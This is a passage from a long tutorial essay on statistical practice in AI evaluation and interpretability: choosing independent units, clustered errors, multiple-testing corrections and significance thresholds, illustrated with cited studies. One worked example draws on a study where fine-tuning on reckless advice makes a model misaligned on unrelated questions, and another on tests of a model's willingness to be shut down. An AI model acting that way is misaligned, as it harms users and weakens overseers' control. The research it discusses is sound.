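Ignoring how questions are grouped makes the standard error three times too small for DROP but only slightly too small for RACE-H, though both are reading tests. A researcher therefore can't reuse a correction from a similar-looking dataset.

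Repeated rollouts of one task are closer to the running example. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) had language-model agents investigate simulated systems, called worlds, by buying experiments and proposing equations. Four agents tried each of their worlds three times. The intraclass correlation of success was 0.66 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 80 worlds. It was 0.45 for GPT 6 Astra and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1, which were tested on only 20 worlds.

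With ρ at 0.66 and three attempts per world, the design effect is 2.32, so DeepSeek's 240 episodes are equivalent to about 103 independent ones. Ten attempts at one world would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent attempts. These values of ρ are far above the 0.05 assumed for the invented agent, but they describe whether a whole attempt succeeds, which depends heavily on how hard the world is. Whether a feature pushes towards a single action may depend much less on the task, so ρ has to be estimated from the same quantity that the claim is about.

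Repeating a task still has some value. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the answers. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

(variance between questions + variance within questions / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part of the variance. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds. Ji and colleagues estimate from their data that running three episodes on each of 27 worlds would measure an agent's success rate with 1.4 to 2 times the variance of running one episode on each of 80 worlds, though both designs use about 80 episodes.

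Paraphrases of one question need the same treatment. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to be shut down. Two of the test sets each have 180 prompts, made up of six rewordings of each of 30 questions, so Kaplan counts 30 units per set. Kaplan also cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

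### One result over rows and over prompts

The choice of unit can decide whether a result passes a significance threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad advice may start to behave badly on unrelated questions. In one experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on reckless financial advice, once normally and once while blocking weight changes along eight directions that earlier misaligned models had used.

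The outcome was a margin, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer to the same question. Nadaf had 195 such pairs of answers, which the paper calls probe rows, but they came from only 75 prompts, with two or three pairs each. The paper used a sign-flip permutation test, which repeatedly reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences and records how often the mean is at least as extreme as the real one. Reversing signs this way would be legitimate if the blocking had no effect.

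| Unit | Number | Change in margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe row | 195 | −0.541 | 0.033 (one-sided) |
| Prompt | 75 | −0.647 | 0.052 |

The effect grew, but the evidence for it weakened. Nadaf's appendix describes pseudoreplication as shrinking the standard error without changing the estimate, which is exactly true only when all groups are the same size. Averaging over rows gives a prompt with three rows more weight than a prompt with two, while averaging within prompts first gives every prompt the same weight. Since the second method gave a larger effect, the prompts with two rows must have moved further. The two averages therefore measure slightly different things. The prompt average seems better, since the number of answer pairs per prompt is an accident of how Nadaf built the test.

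The two p-values provide nearly equal evidence, but Nadaf set a threshold of p < 0.05 before the run, and the result meets it only when the test treats rows as the unit. Nadaf reports both versions and identifies the prompt as the proper unit for the paper.

Treating rows as independent can also make a claim that an effect is absent look better supported than it is. In another experiment, Nadaf tested whether editing the weights after training reduced misalignment more than it reduced the model's ability to write villains on request, and found no difference. When computed over rows, the 95% interval for the difference lay within a band of ±0.4 standard deviations that Nadaf had fixed in advance, which would have supported the claim that any difference is small. But the 195 rows about misalignment came from only 75 prompts, and the 120 rows about villains from 24 items. When computed over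 prompts and items, the interval extended beyond the band, so the experiment could not rule out a difference of a size that Nadaf considered interesting.

The gap between rows and units can be much larger than this. One of Nadaf's test sets had 5,200 judged answers to 8 questions.

### Averaging, resampling and modelling

The simplest remedy is to compute one number per unit and run an ordinary test on those numbers. For the invented agent this means 20 shares, one per task, and their spread also shows how uncertain the 52% is. Under the correlations assumed above, the shares would have a standard deviation of about 12.9 percentage points, so the standard error would be 12.9/√20, or about 2.9 points, the same as the design effect gives.

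*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al.), for example, took 20 solutions and measured in two ways how strongly each sentence affects each later sentence in the same solution. One method was resampling, and the other was blocking the model's attention to a sentence so that later text could not draw on it directly. Each solution had two tables of scores, with between 1,000 and 40,000 entries, and the aim was to see whether the two tables agreed.

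Pooling all the entries would have given more than 100,000 pairs and a tiny p-value. Bogdan argues against pooling with a hypothetical split in which the tables agree in 11 solutions and disagree in 9. Chance clearly might have reversed that split, but pooling would turn it into something like 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, which looks decisive. Pooling can also create a correlation if some solutions have higher scores than others in both tables.

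He therefore calculated one correlation per solution and reported the average and how many were positive (18 of 20). In a later version of the analysis, Bogdan and colleagues report that 19 of 20 were positive, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27).

If each solution were as likely to have a negative correlation as a positive one, a split at least as extreme as 19 to 1 would have a probability of about 0.00004. Even this overstates the evidence, because the 20 solutions come from only 10 problems. At least nine of the ten problems must have a positive average correlation, which gives a p-value of 0.02 or less. The evidence still supports the finding, but far more weakly than 100,000 pairs would have suggested.

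Averaging works with few units if the researcher uses the t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from little data. The 95% interval is then suitably wide, extending 2.09 standard errors to each side with 20 units and 2.78 with five. A sign-flip test on the averages of five units cannot reach significance at 0.05, however large the effect, because there are only 32 patterns of signs and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

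Clustered standard errors are convenient for regressions and for groups of unequal size, but they need more groups. The formula estimates how much groups vary from the groups themselves, so with few groups the standard error tends to be too small. Rules of thumb for the minimum range from about 20 to 50 groups, and the invented agent's 20 tasks are at the bottom of that range.

A *cluster bootstrap* draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method is useful for medians, ratios and other quantities whose intervals have no simple formula. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that implements it. Resampling single rows instead of groups would repeat the original mistake of treating rows as independent.

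The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when there are few groups. For the mean of five groups, its standard error is about 11% too small on average. Nadaf describes a worse case, in which the bootstrap could not have given a null result. The analysis tested whether misalignment grows with the number of topics in the bad training data, using three mixtures of two topics and one mixture of four. Estimating a slope requires both kinds of mixture, so every usable resample contained the same four-topic mixture, and every slope was positive. Nadaf left the slope out of the paper.

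A *mixed model*, also called a multilevel model, describes all the levels at once. For the running example it could be

score = overall mean + task effect + rollout effect + remainder,

where the model estimates how much each of the three last terms varies. Its advantage is that it estimates the correlations instead of assuming them, and it can handle predictors that change from step to step. If a predictor's effect differs between tasks, the model must allow for that, or it will treat an effect found in a few tasks as if it held equally in all of them. With few tasks the estimated variation between them is very unstable. It may even come out as zero by chance, in which case the model behaves as though the task made no difference. Bogdan considers such a model the most correct choice in principle, but he prefers averages because most readers in interpretability will not know the method. That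 seems right for a simple mean or correlation, and less so when several predictors vary within each rollout.

### Probes that recognise the response

Dependence can also produce misleading results with classifiers, even when no p-value is involved. Bogdan recorded a small reasoning model's activations at every token while it answered 50 multiple-choice questions, which gave over 10,000 examples. He trained a linear classifier to identify which of the 50 responses a token came from, using five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the examples and tests on the remaining fifth, repeating until each fifth has been tested once. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. He was surprised enough to suspect an error, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

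Suppose a researcher trains a probe on activations to predict whether the model's answer will be incorrect. Every token in a response has the same label, correct or incorrect. If a random split puts some tokens from every response into the training data, the probe could score very well on the test tokens by identifying which response they came from, without learning anything about correctness.

*Group-wise cross-validation* prevents this by keeping all tokens of a response on the same side of the split. Bush and colleagues similarly tested their Sokoban agent's probes on separate episodes. If several responses answer the same question, they should be grouped together, since the probe might otherwise learn to recognise questions.

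The method makes the test valid, but the probe can still learn peculiarities of the training responses, so adding more tokens from the same responses may even make the probe worse. Bogdan once solved this by keeping a single token from each response. The method also doesn't add evidence. The correctness example has only 50 labels, so a probe's accuracy is about as uncertain as a percentage based on 50 cases, however many tokens there are. With ten responses, moving one or two to another fold could change the result substantially.

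### When the training run is the unit

As with the maze agent, each trained network is only one observation of its training method, so more rollouts of one network cannot support a claim about that method.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) shows how misleading one observation can be. On a copy of a job-search site, an agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots never clicked the filter for remote jobs because it wrongly believed the filter was already on. An earlier draft of the paper reported 0 successes out of 14 across four attempts to train the click into the agent's weights, and concluded that training could not fix this kind of error.

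Sahu and Pandey then repeated the training with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. The five agents clicked correctly on 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of screens from new rollouts, an average of 53%, compared with 5% before training. Sahu and Pandey withdrew their conclusion and now regard the earlier zero as a draw from the low end of a very wide distribution.

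Their own 95% interval for that average, 44% to 63%, has the same problem. It comes from resampling 105 individual results, 21 screens for each of the five agents. This treats each screen as an independent observation, although the agents clearly differ far more than such an interval allows. A t interval based on the five training runs would extend from about 5% to beyond 100%. The impossible upper limit means that the t distribution is a poor fit for five values in two clumps, but this interval better reflects how little five runs can establish about the average. The individual runs do clearly show that training can sometimes produce the click.

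Changing the seed may not be enough to make a new training run independent. Sahu and Pandey also trained agents on three separately collected batches of data, with eight seeds per batch. For the remote-jobs filter, the batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for at most 10%. Most of the rest was variation between runs that neither batch nor seed explained. Three batches are too few to estimate the 48% precisely. But when they used subsamples of one batch instead of new batches, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and no runs failed completely. The subsamples shared a source of variation, as steps in a rollout do.

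The number of training runs a claim needs depends on the claim and on how much results vary between runs. Sahu and Pandey calculate that five or fewer runs are enough to show that training has some effect, but that distinguishing success rates 18 percentage points apart would take about 46 runs per condition. In other settings, training runs differ much less. Nadaf compared training on four topics together with adding up four separately trained weight changes. The two methods differed by 12.6 in the log-probability of misaligned answers, while the average varied between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.2. Nadaf added this variance to the interval because resampling prompts accounts for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

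### Matching the unit to the claim

The number of independent observations in a dataset depends on the estimand, specifically on what the researcher wants to generalise to. The same dataset can therefore have different correct sample sizes for different estimands.

With the correlations assumed above, the 52% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points if the claim concerns only the 20 tasks in the study. The tasks are then fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the rollouts, which would differ if the agent tried the same tasks again. If the claim covers all similar tasks, differences between tasks add to the uncertainty, and the standard error is 2.9 points. The 52% is not significantly above 50% in either case, but a larger effect could easily be significant for the 20 tasks and not for all similar tasks.

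Ji and colleagues tested GPT 6 Astra on 80 worlds from 20 domains, such as ecology and mechanics, and it solved 48. They report that the 95% interval for its success rate is 52.5% to 67.5% for these 20 domains and 46.3% to 73.8% for a new sample of domains.

| The claim covers | Independent unit |
|---|---|
| More runs on the same tasks | Rollout |
| New tasks of the same kind | Task or prompt |
| New kinds of task | Domain |
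| Other networks trained in the same way | Training run, with newly collected data if the data would vary |

The second row assumes that the tasks resemble a random sample of the tasks the claim covers, which is doubtful when researchers write or select the prompts themselves. The last row would apply if someone used results from the maze agent or from a model trained on Diplomacy to make a general claim about training.

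In *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, Schank disputes Hurlbert's reasoning. The term "pseudoreplication" combines the worry that data points depend on each other with the worry that the experiment samples from something narrower than the hypothesis covers. Schank separates the two and argues that both rest on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence. Hurlbert, replying to critics some twenty years after the original paper, agrees that certain experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests.

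Clustered standard errors account for dependence among observations, but they cannot help when the data contain only one unit of the kind the claim is about. If the claim is about networks trained a certain way, for example, rollouts from a single network give no information about how much results vary between training runs. The researcher must then either train more networks or limit the claim to the one they studied.

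## How should a search through thousands of features be corrected?

So far the researcher in this example has tested one SAE feature. Suppose the autoencoder has 20,000 features and the researcher tests them all on the same 20 tasks. If none of them is related to the agent's actions, about 1,000 (5%) will still have a p-value of 0.05 or less. Even the earlier p-value of 0.00006 would be unremarkable, because on average 1.3 unrelated features would have a p-value that low. If the features were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be about 72%.

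A correction for multiple testing can limit either of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level, with no real effects, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, with the share counted as zero when there are none. Benjamini and Hochberg proposed it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) for cases where a few errors among many findings would do little harm. If no effect is real, the two rates are equal, because every significant result is then false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is the same or lower, so a method that controls only this rate can be less strict.

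### Three corrections and a list of ten p-values

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20,000 features, the threshold is 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% no matter how the features are correlated, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

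Correction reduces statistical power. With the correlations assumed earlier, a feature tested on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. A feature tested alone would need a share of about 56% to be significant, but under Bonferroni it would need about 69%.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) describes a method that gives the same protection with a little more power. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The protection holds because all the features that pass before the first one with no effect have real effects. If m₀ features have no effect, at least m₀ tests therefore remain at that point, and the threshold is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of those m₀ features has a p-value below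 0.05/m₀ is at most 5%.

Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni's, but the gain is tiny in a search of 20,000 features. After 100 findings, Holm's p-value threshold has risen only from 0.00000250 to 0.00000251.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most q × i/m, where m is the number of tests. Every p-value up to that rank counts as a finding. The table applies this to ten invented p-values, with q at 0.05.

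| Rank | p-value | Holm's bar | Benjamini–Hochberg bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0110 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0210 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.0410 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.0620 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2100 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.4700 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.8300 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six results are significant. Bonferroni keeps one, since only one p-value, 0.0008, is below 0.005, and Holm keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five, because rank 5 is the last rank whose p-value meets its threshold. Those five include rank 4, even though its p-value of 0.0210 is above the threshold for that rank.

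The procedure estimates what share of the findings are false. With ten tests, a cut at 0.024 would give at most 0.24 false positives on average. Five results pass that cut, so the estimated false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. A cut at 0.041 would admit a sixth result but raise the estimate to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is above the 5% limit. If 400 of the 20,000 features had p-values of 0.001 or less, where chance alone would give about 20, the estimate would be 20/400, or 5%, and the procedure would accept all 400. That cut is 400 times more lenient than Bonferroni's.

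The choice of error rate can determine whether a medical trial's result counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a heart-attack trial whose report had drawn conclusions from 15 uncorrected comparisons. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.013 for the fourth-smallest p-value.

### What correlated features do to the guarantee

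Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but SAE features are rarely independent, since several may respond to nearly the same thing. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, showed that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high test statistic for a feature with no effect must never make high statistics for other features less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet this condition if the statistics for features with no effect aren't negatively correlated with any others.

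The invented search may not meet the positive-dependence condition. An autoencoder that represents something with one feature tends not to use a similar one at the same time, which can produce negative correlations. The tests are also two-sided, since a feature could push towards or against the chosen action, and Benjamini and Yekutieli left open how far their result extends to two-sided tests. Their fallback, which holds under any dependence, is to divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the sum is 2.93, and only the smallest p-value in the table would survive. For 20,000 tests the sum is about 10.5, so a target of 5% becomes about 0.5%. This is probably too cautious for most searches, because when no effect is real, the full correction is needed only for a joint distribution that Benjamini and Yekutieli call "quite bizarre".

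Correlation causes a second difficulty even when the guarantee holds, because the guarantee is about an average over repeated studies. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of notes on the website of MIT's mathematics department, considers the extreme case in which all the tests are copies of one test and no effect is real. With q at 5%, 95% of studies would produce no findings, and in the other 5% every feature would test as significant. The false discovery rate is exactly 5%, but in any study with findings, all of them are false. A group of near-duplicate features could behave much like this.

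*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) overlooks the difference between an average over many studies and the result of a single study. Enkhbayar searched the 32,768 features of a small language model's autoencoder for those related to whether a film review is positive. He kept the 512 most active on 4,096 sentences and gave each a *knockoff*, an artificial copy that imitates the feature's correlations with the others but has no connection of its own with the reviews. A feature counted as a finding if its weight in a regression exceeded its knockoff's by a large enough margin. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features qualified.

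The share of false positives among the 129 features should average at most 10% over repetitions of the whole analysis, but it could be higher in this one, so Enkhbayar is wrong to write that researchers can report "at most 10%" of the 129 as false positives. The knockoffs also came from a normal distribution, which is a rough match for activations that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar treats the other 383 features as noise, but a method that limits false positives does not limit how many real effects it misses.

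Narrowing the search to 512 features was legitimate because Enkhbayar ranked features by activity without using the reviews' labels. A filter that doesn't use the outcome reduces the number of tests without favouring chance results.

### Permuting whole tasks and keeping the largest statistic

A permutation test based on the largest statistic can take advantage of correlation between features, which corrections that use only p-values can't do. For the invented search, the test would go as follows.

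1. For every feature and task, calculate how far the feature's share lies from 50%. Then divide each feature's average over the 20 tasks by its standard error.
2. Choose a random sign, plus or minus, for each task, and multiply all the features' deviations in that task by it.
3. Recalculate the 20,000 statistics and record only the largest, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
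5. Declare a feature significant if its real statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

If no feature has an effect, and deviations in either direction are equally likely, the largest real statistic is one more draw from the same distribution of maxima, so the chance that at least one feature passes is about 5%. Each sign applies to all features at once, which preserves the correlations between them. If all 20,000 features were copies of one feature, the threshold would be no higher than for a single test.

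All steps in a task must get the same sign because tasks are the independent units. Flipping each step's sign separately would remove the correlation between steps of the same task and make the maxima far too small. Correcting for the search does not fix p-values that treat steps as independent. With the correlations assumed earlier, these p-values would fall below even the Bonferroni threshold for about 41% of unrelated features, or more than 8,000 of the 20,000.

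Other questions need different permutations. To test whether a feature is more active in successful attempts, the researcher could shuffle the labels "success" and "failure" among the ten attempts at each task. All the steps in an attempt would have to receive the same label.

The number of units limits how small the p-value from a sign-flip test can be. Five units can't reach 0.05, and the same limit matters when searching thousands of features. Twenty tasks have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of signs, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/1,048,576, or about 0.0000019, just below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0000025. A feature can pass only if its effect has the same sign in all 20 tasks. A feature with a strong effect in one direction in 19 tasks and a slight effect in the other direction in the last would fail, however large its average effect.

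With 10 tasks the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, so no feature could pass. Benjamini–Hochberg would hardly help, because it could yield a finding only if at least 782 features each leaned the same way in all ten tasks, and about 39 would do so by chance. A t-test could produce a smaller p-value, but only by assuming a normal distribution far out in the tails, where ten values give no evidence about the distribution's shape.

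The test on the largest statistic avoids part of this limit because it compares the sizes of the statistics across features and requires a p-value of only 0.05. Even with ten tasks, one very large statistic could exceed nearly all the maxima.

It also needs less computing than a Bonferroni correction. As Chandrahas points out, a random sample of sign patterns can't give a p-value below 1/(number of patterns + 1), so meeting the Bonferroni threshold for 20,000 features would take about 400,000 patterns. Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine language models' benchmark scores seems to reach this limit. For five of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, the corrected p-value is exactly 0.0036, which is 36 comparisons times 0.0001, the smallest p-value that 9,999 permutations can give. These five gaps may therefore be much better supported than those p-values indicate.

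### Choosing and measuring on the same data

A correction makes the p-value valid but leaves the estimated effect too large. If all 20,000 features were unrelated to the actions and independent of each other, the most extreme would typically have a share of about 62% or 38%, but on new tasks it would average 50%. Top-ranked features with real effects are usually overestimated too, because chance helped them rank highly.

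Neuroscientists had a long dispute about how to correct such searches in brain scans, which divide the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues asked how researchers had found correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. They surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles. More than half had calculated a correlation for every voxel, then reported the average of only those above a threshold. Such an average must be high, since the threshold removed all the low values.

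Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) called the general problem *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 42% had at least one analysis that used the same data to select and to measure, without making the two independent. Many of the effects in those papers may have been real but smaller than reported, so the 42% is not the share of conclusions that were wrong.

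The same thing happens in interpretability when a researcher picks the layer where a probe works best and reports the probe's accuracy on the rollouts used to pick the layer. It also happens when someone labels a feature after reading its strongest examples and then uses those examples to show that the label fits.

The usual remedy is to choose features on part of the data and test only those features on the rest, the *held-out* data. As with probes, the split has to follow the independent unit. Suppose the researcher puts five of each task's ten attempts in each half. Under the same assumptions, the most extreme of 20,000 unrelated features might have a share of about 63% in the first half. It would still average about 58% in the second, because both halves come from the same 20 tasks and share their peculiarities. The 58% is a fair estimate for those tasks, but the share would fall back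 to 50% on new ones. For a claim about new tasks, the researcher should choose features on some tasks and test them on others.

Choosing features on some tasks and testing them on others leaves less data for each step, but it can make a test possible when there are few tasks. With ten held-out tasks, the smallest p-value a two-sided sign-flip test can give is 2/1024, or about 0.00195. A Bonferroni correction for 20,000 features sets the threshold at 0.0000025, so no feature could pass. If the other tasks are used to select at most 25 features, the threshold is at least 0.05/25, or 0.002, which a feature can pass.

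### How HypotheSAEs selects and tests

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method on this principle. HypotheSAEs finds statements about texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. It trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning), then fits a *Lasso* regression, which penalises large weights so that most become zero. It adjusts the penalty until 20 features remain, and a language model labels each one with a description such as "asks a question directly to the reader".

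These labels are the hypotheses. A second model marks which held-out texts fit each label, and Movva and colleagues regress the outcome on all 20 sets of marks together. They count a hypothesis as significant if its p-value is below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods.

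The autoencoder for the speeches had 4,096 features, but the correction rightly counts only 20 tests, because the held-out speeches played no part in choosing the 20. If all 60 hypotheses had been false, about 0.15 would have passed on average. Some of the 15 that failed may be true, since a hypothesis can also fail because another in the same regression is nearly the same.

Testing the label instead of the feature matters too. Movva and colleagues measure predictiveness as the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, and prove that

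|difference for the label − difference for the feature| ≤ (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(p₁, p₂).

Precision and recall measure how well the label matches the feature's activity, p₁ is the share of texts that don't fit the label, and p₂ is the share that don't activate the feature. For rare features the denominator is close to 1, so with precision and recall of 0.8 the two differences could be about 0.2 apart. All but one of the significant differences for headlines were 0.16 or smaller, so at that level of agreement a predictive feature would not guarantee a predictive label. The support for the claim therefore comes from the held-out test.

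According to the appendix of *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, no headline appears in both the training and the held-out data, even if the website used it in several experiments. All excerpts of one speech stay in the same split, and the held-out data contain only one excerpt per speech. But the appendix does not mention splitting by speaker. Because a few hundred politicians gave all the speeches, a feature could predict party partly from the habits of individual speakers. The claim is therefore well supported for new speeches by the same people, but less so for other politicians.

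The strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans held the majority in that Congress and ran its business, so the phrase may reflect their role more than their views. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to let researchers account for such background variables when selecting features.

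Correcting for multiple comparisons and testing on held-out data can show that a feature is associated with an output, but not that it affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features with Benjamini–Hochberg on 7,063 prompts and measured their effects on 1,755 other prompts. In one example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards, but it agrees with their general result. When removing a feature had any effect, predictions based on association had the right direction in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes inside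 the network, had the right direction in 91–97%.

### What belongs to one family of tests

All these corrections depend on the number of tests in the *family*, the set of tests that share one error rate. For example, a search through 20,000 features in each of 12 layers, at 5 positions in the text and with 3 wordings of the prompt, involves 3.6 million tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.000000014. A sign-flip test can produce a p-value that small with 28 tasks, but not with 20.

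A sensible rule is to correct for every test that could have led to the researcher's claim. If a striking feature in any layer would have led to the claim "the agent has a feature that promotes its actions", the correction should cover all the layers, but if the claim was about layer 7 from the start, it should cover only that layer. Unreported tests count too. Chandrahas highlights only the eight gaps between neighbouring models, but corrects for all 36 pairs because the library had compared them all.

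In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) predicted that language models would explain a tool's failure at greater length as failures became rarer, up to a point where the explanations would collapse. Over all the data, explanations simply became shorter. In one of five ways of asking for them, their length rose to a peak of 28.4 words and then levelled off without collapsing. Mao argues that this way of asking, which required an explanation immediately after each failure, fits the hypothesis best. That is plausible, but the prediction had five chances to come partly true, so a new experiment with only that condition would be more convincing.

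Researchers can reasonably disagree about which tests belong in the same family. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a dispute over a 1979 study of lead exposure in children. The study had 35 outcomes in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of language and reaction time. Controlling the family-wise error rate within each group gives six significant harms, while treating all 35 outcomes as one family gives two. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives nine either way.

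This stability is one reason to prefer the false discovery rate in large searches. Benjamini and Yekutieli add that controlling it separately in several families of tests also controls it overall, provided the families are large and each contains some real effects. But a researcher can loosen the significance threshold by adding tests that are certain to succeed. Adding 15 p-values close to zero to the list of ten would move the result at 0.0410 to rank 21 of 25, where the threshold is 0.042, making it significant.

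Confidence intervals need the same correction. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) warns that ordinary intervals are too optimistic when a researcher scans many parts of a network and reports the best. The simplest fix is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of parts. For scores between 0 and 1, one of the paper's intervals extends √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) to each side of the average, where δ is the permitted error rate and n is the number of independent tests. With δ at 0.05 and n at 2,000, this is 0.030 for one part and 0.058 for each of 20,000. The larger search nearly doubles the width, and restoring it would take about 3.7 times as many independent tests. That may be practical for a researcher who can easily generate new tasks.

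### The case against routine correction

Some statisticians reject these corrections altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that a correction reduces false positives only by missing more real effects. In his view, routine correction assumes that chance is the first explanation for what researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He thought scientists should be willing to explore leads that may prove wrong. Oddly, a correction also weakens the evidence for one association because the researcher looked at others.

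In their reply, *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful* (1991), Greenland and Robins agreed with Rothman where the only aim is to report and interpret the data, provided one gives up the usual error-rate reading of p-values. When researchers must make decisions, such as which leads to follow, they recommended moving each estimate towards the average of all of them, by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimates are. Suppose the 20,000 shares have a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, and sampling error alone would produce one of 2.9. Only about 31% of the variance then reflects real differences between features, and the best estimate for a feature observed at 62% would be about 54%. This adjustment corrects for exaggeration, which significance tests do not.

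Benjamini and Hochberg point out that too many false leads from screening burden the next stage of research. A laboratory can check one wrong lead among ten associations with a single follow-up study, but checking a thousand false features would take years.

Rothman's argument against correction is strongest when a study examines a modest number of associations, has a reason for each, and reports them all. A search through an SAE dictionary instead tests thousands of features, most of which have no particular reason to be related to the behaviour, and readers usually see only the few that stood out. Some correction is therefore needed before anyone claims that a particular feature matters. A researcher can still follow Rothman while exploring, using a lenient threshold or none, as long as the claim rests on results from new tasks, corrected for every feature tested on them.

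## How small must a p-value be, and how large an effect?

The corrections for a search through 20,000 features all started from a threshold of 0.05, a convention that statisticians have debated for decades. The debate is different for rollouts because researchers can often generate enough of them for even a negligible effect to pass almost any threshold.

### Where the convention comes from

Ronald Fisher, who developed significance tests in the 1920s, worked with a single hypothesis, the null, and regarded a smaller p-value as stronger evidence against it. He used 0.05 in calculations but warned against prescribing any particular threshold (Machete, 2026, *Statistical Significance Revisited*).

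From 1928, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson turned the test into a decision rule. They added an alternative hypothesis, which let researchers calculate how often a test would miss a real effect. The researcher first fixes an acceptable rate of false positives, then chooses the test that misses the fewest real effects. If that rate is 5%, p-values of 0.049 and 0.0001 lead to the same decision. Fisher was dismayed and accused Neyman and Pearson of mental confusion.

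Researchers today commonly mix the two approaches. They use a fixed threshold, as Neyman and Pearson did, but rarely choose it by weighing false positives against false negatives. They then read the p-value as a measure of evidence, as Fisher did.

### Lower the threshold, justify it or abandon it

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) proposed a default p-value threshold of 0.005 for claims of new discoveries, with results between 0.005 and 0.05 called "suggestive". Their first argument uses the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4 in favour of a real effect, while 0.005 corresponds to 14 to 26. If there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones, the null hypothesis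 is still about three times as probable as the alternative when the p-value is exactly 0.05.

Their second argument concerns the share of significant findings that are false:

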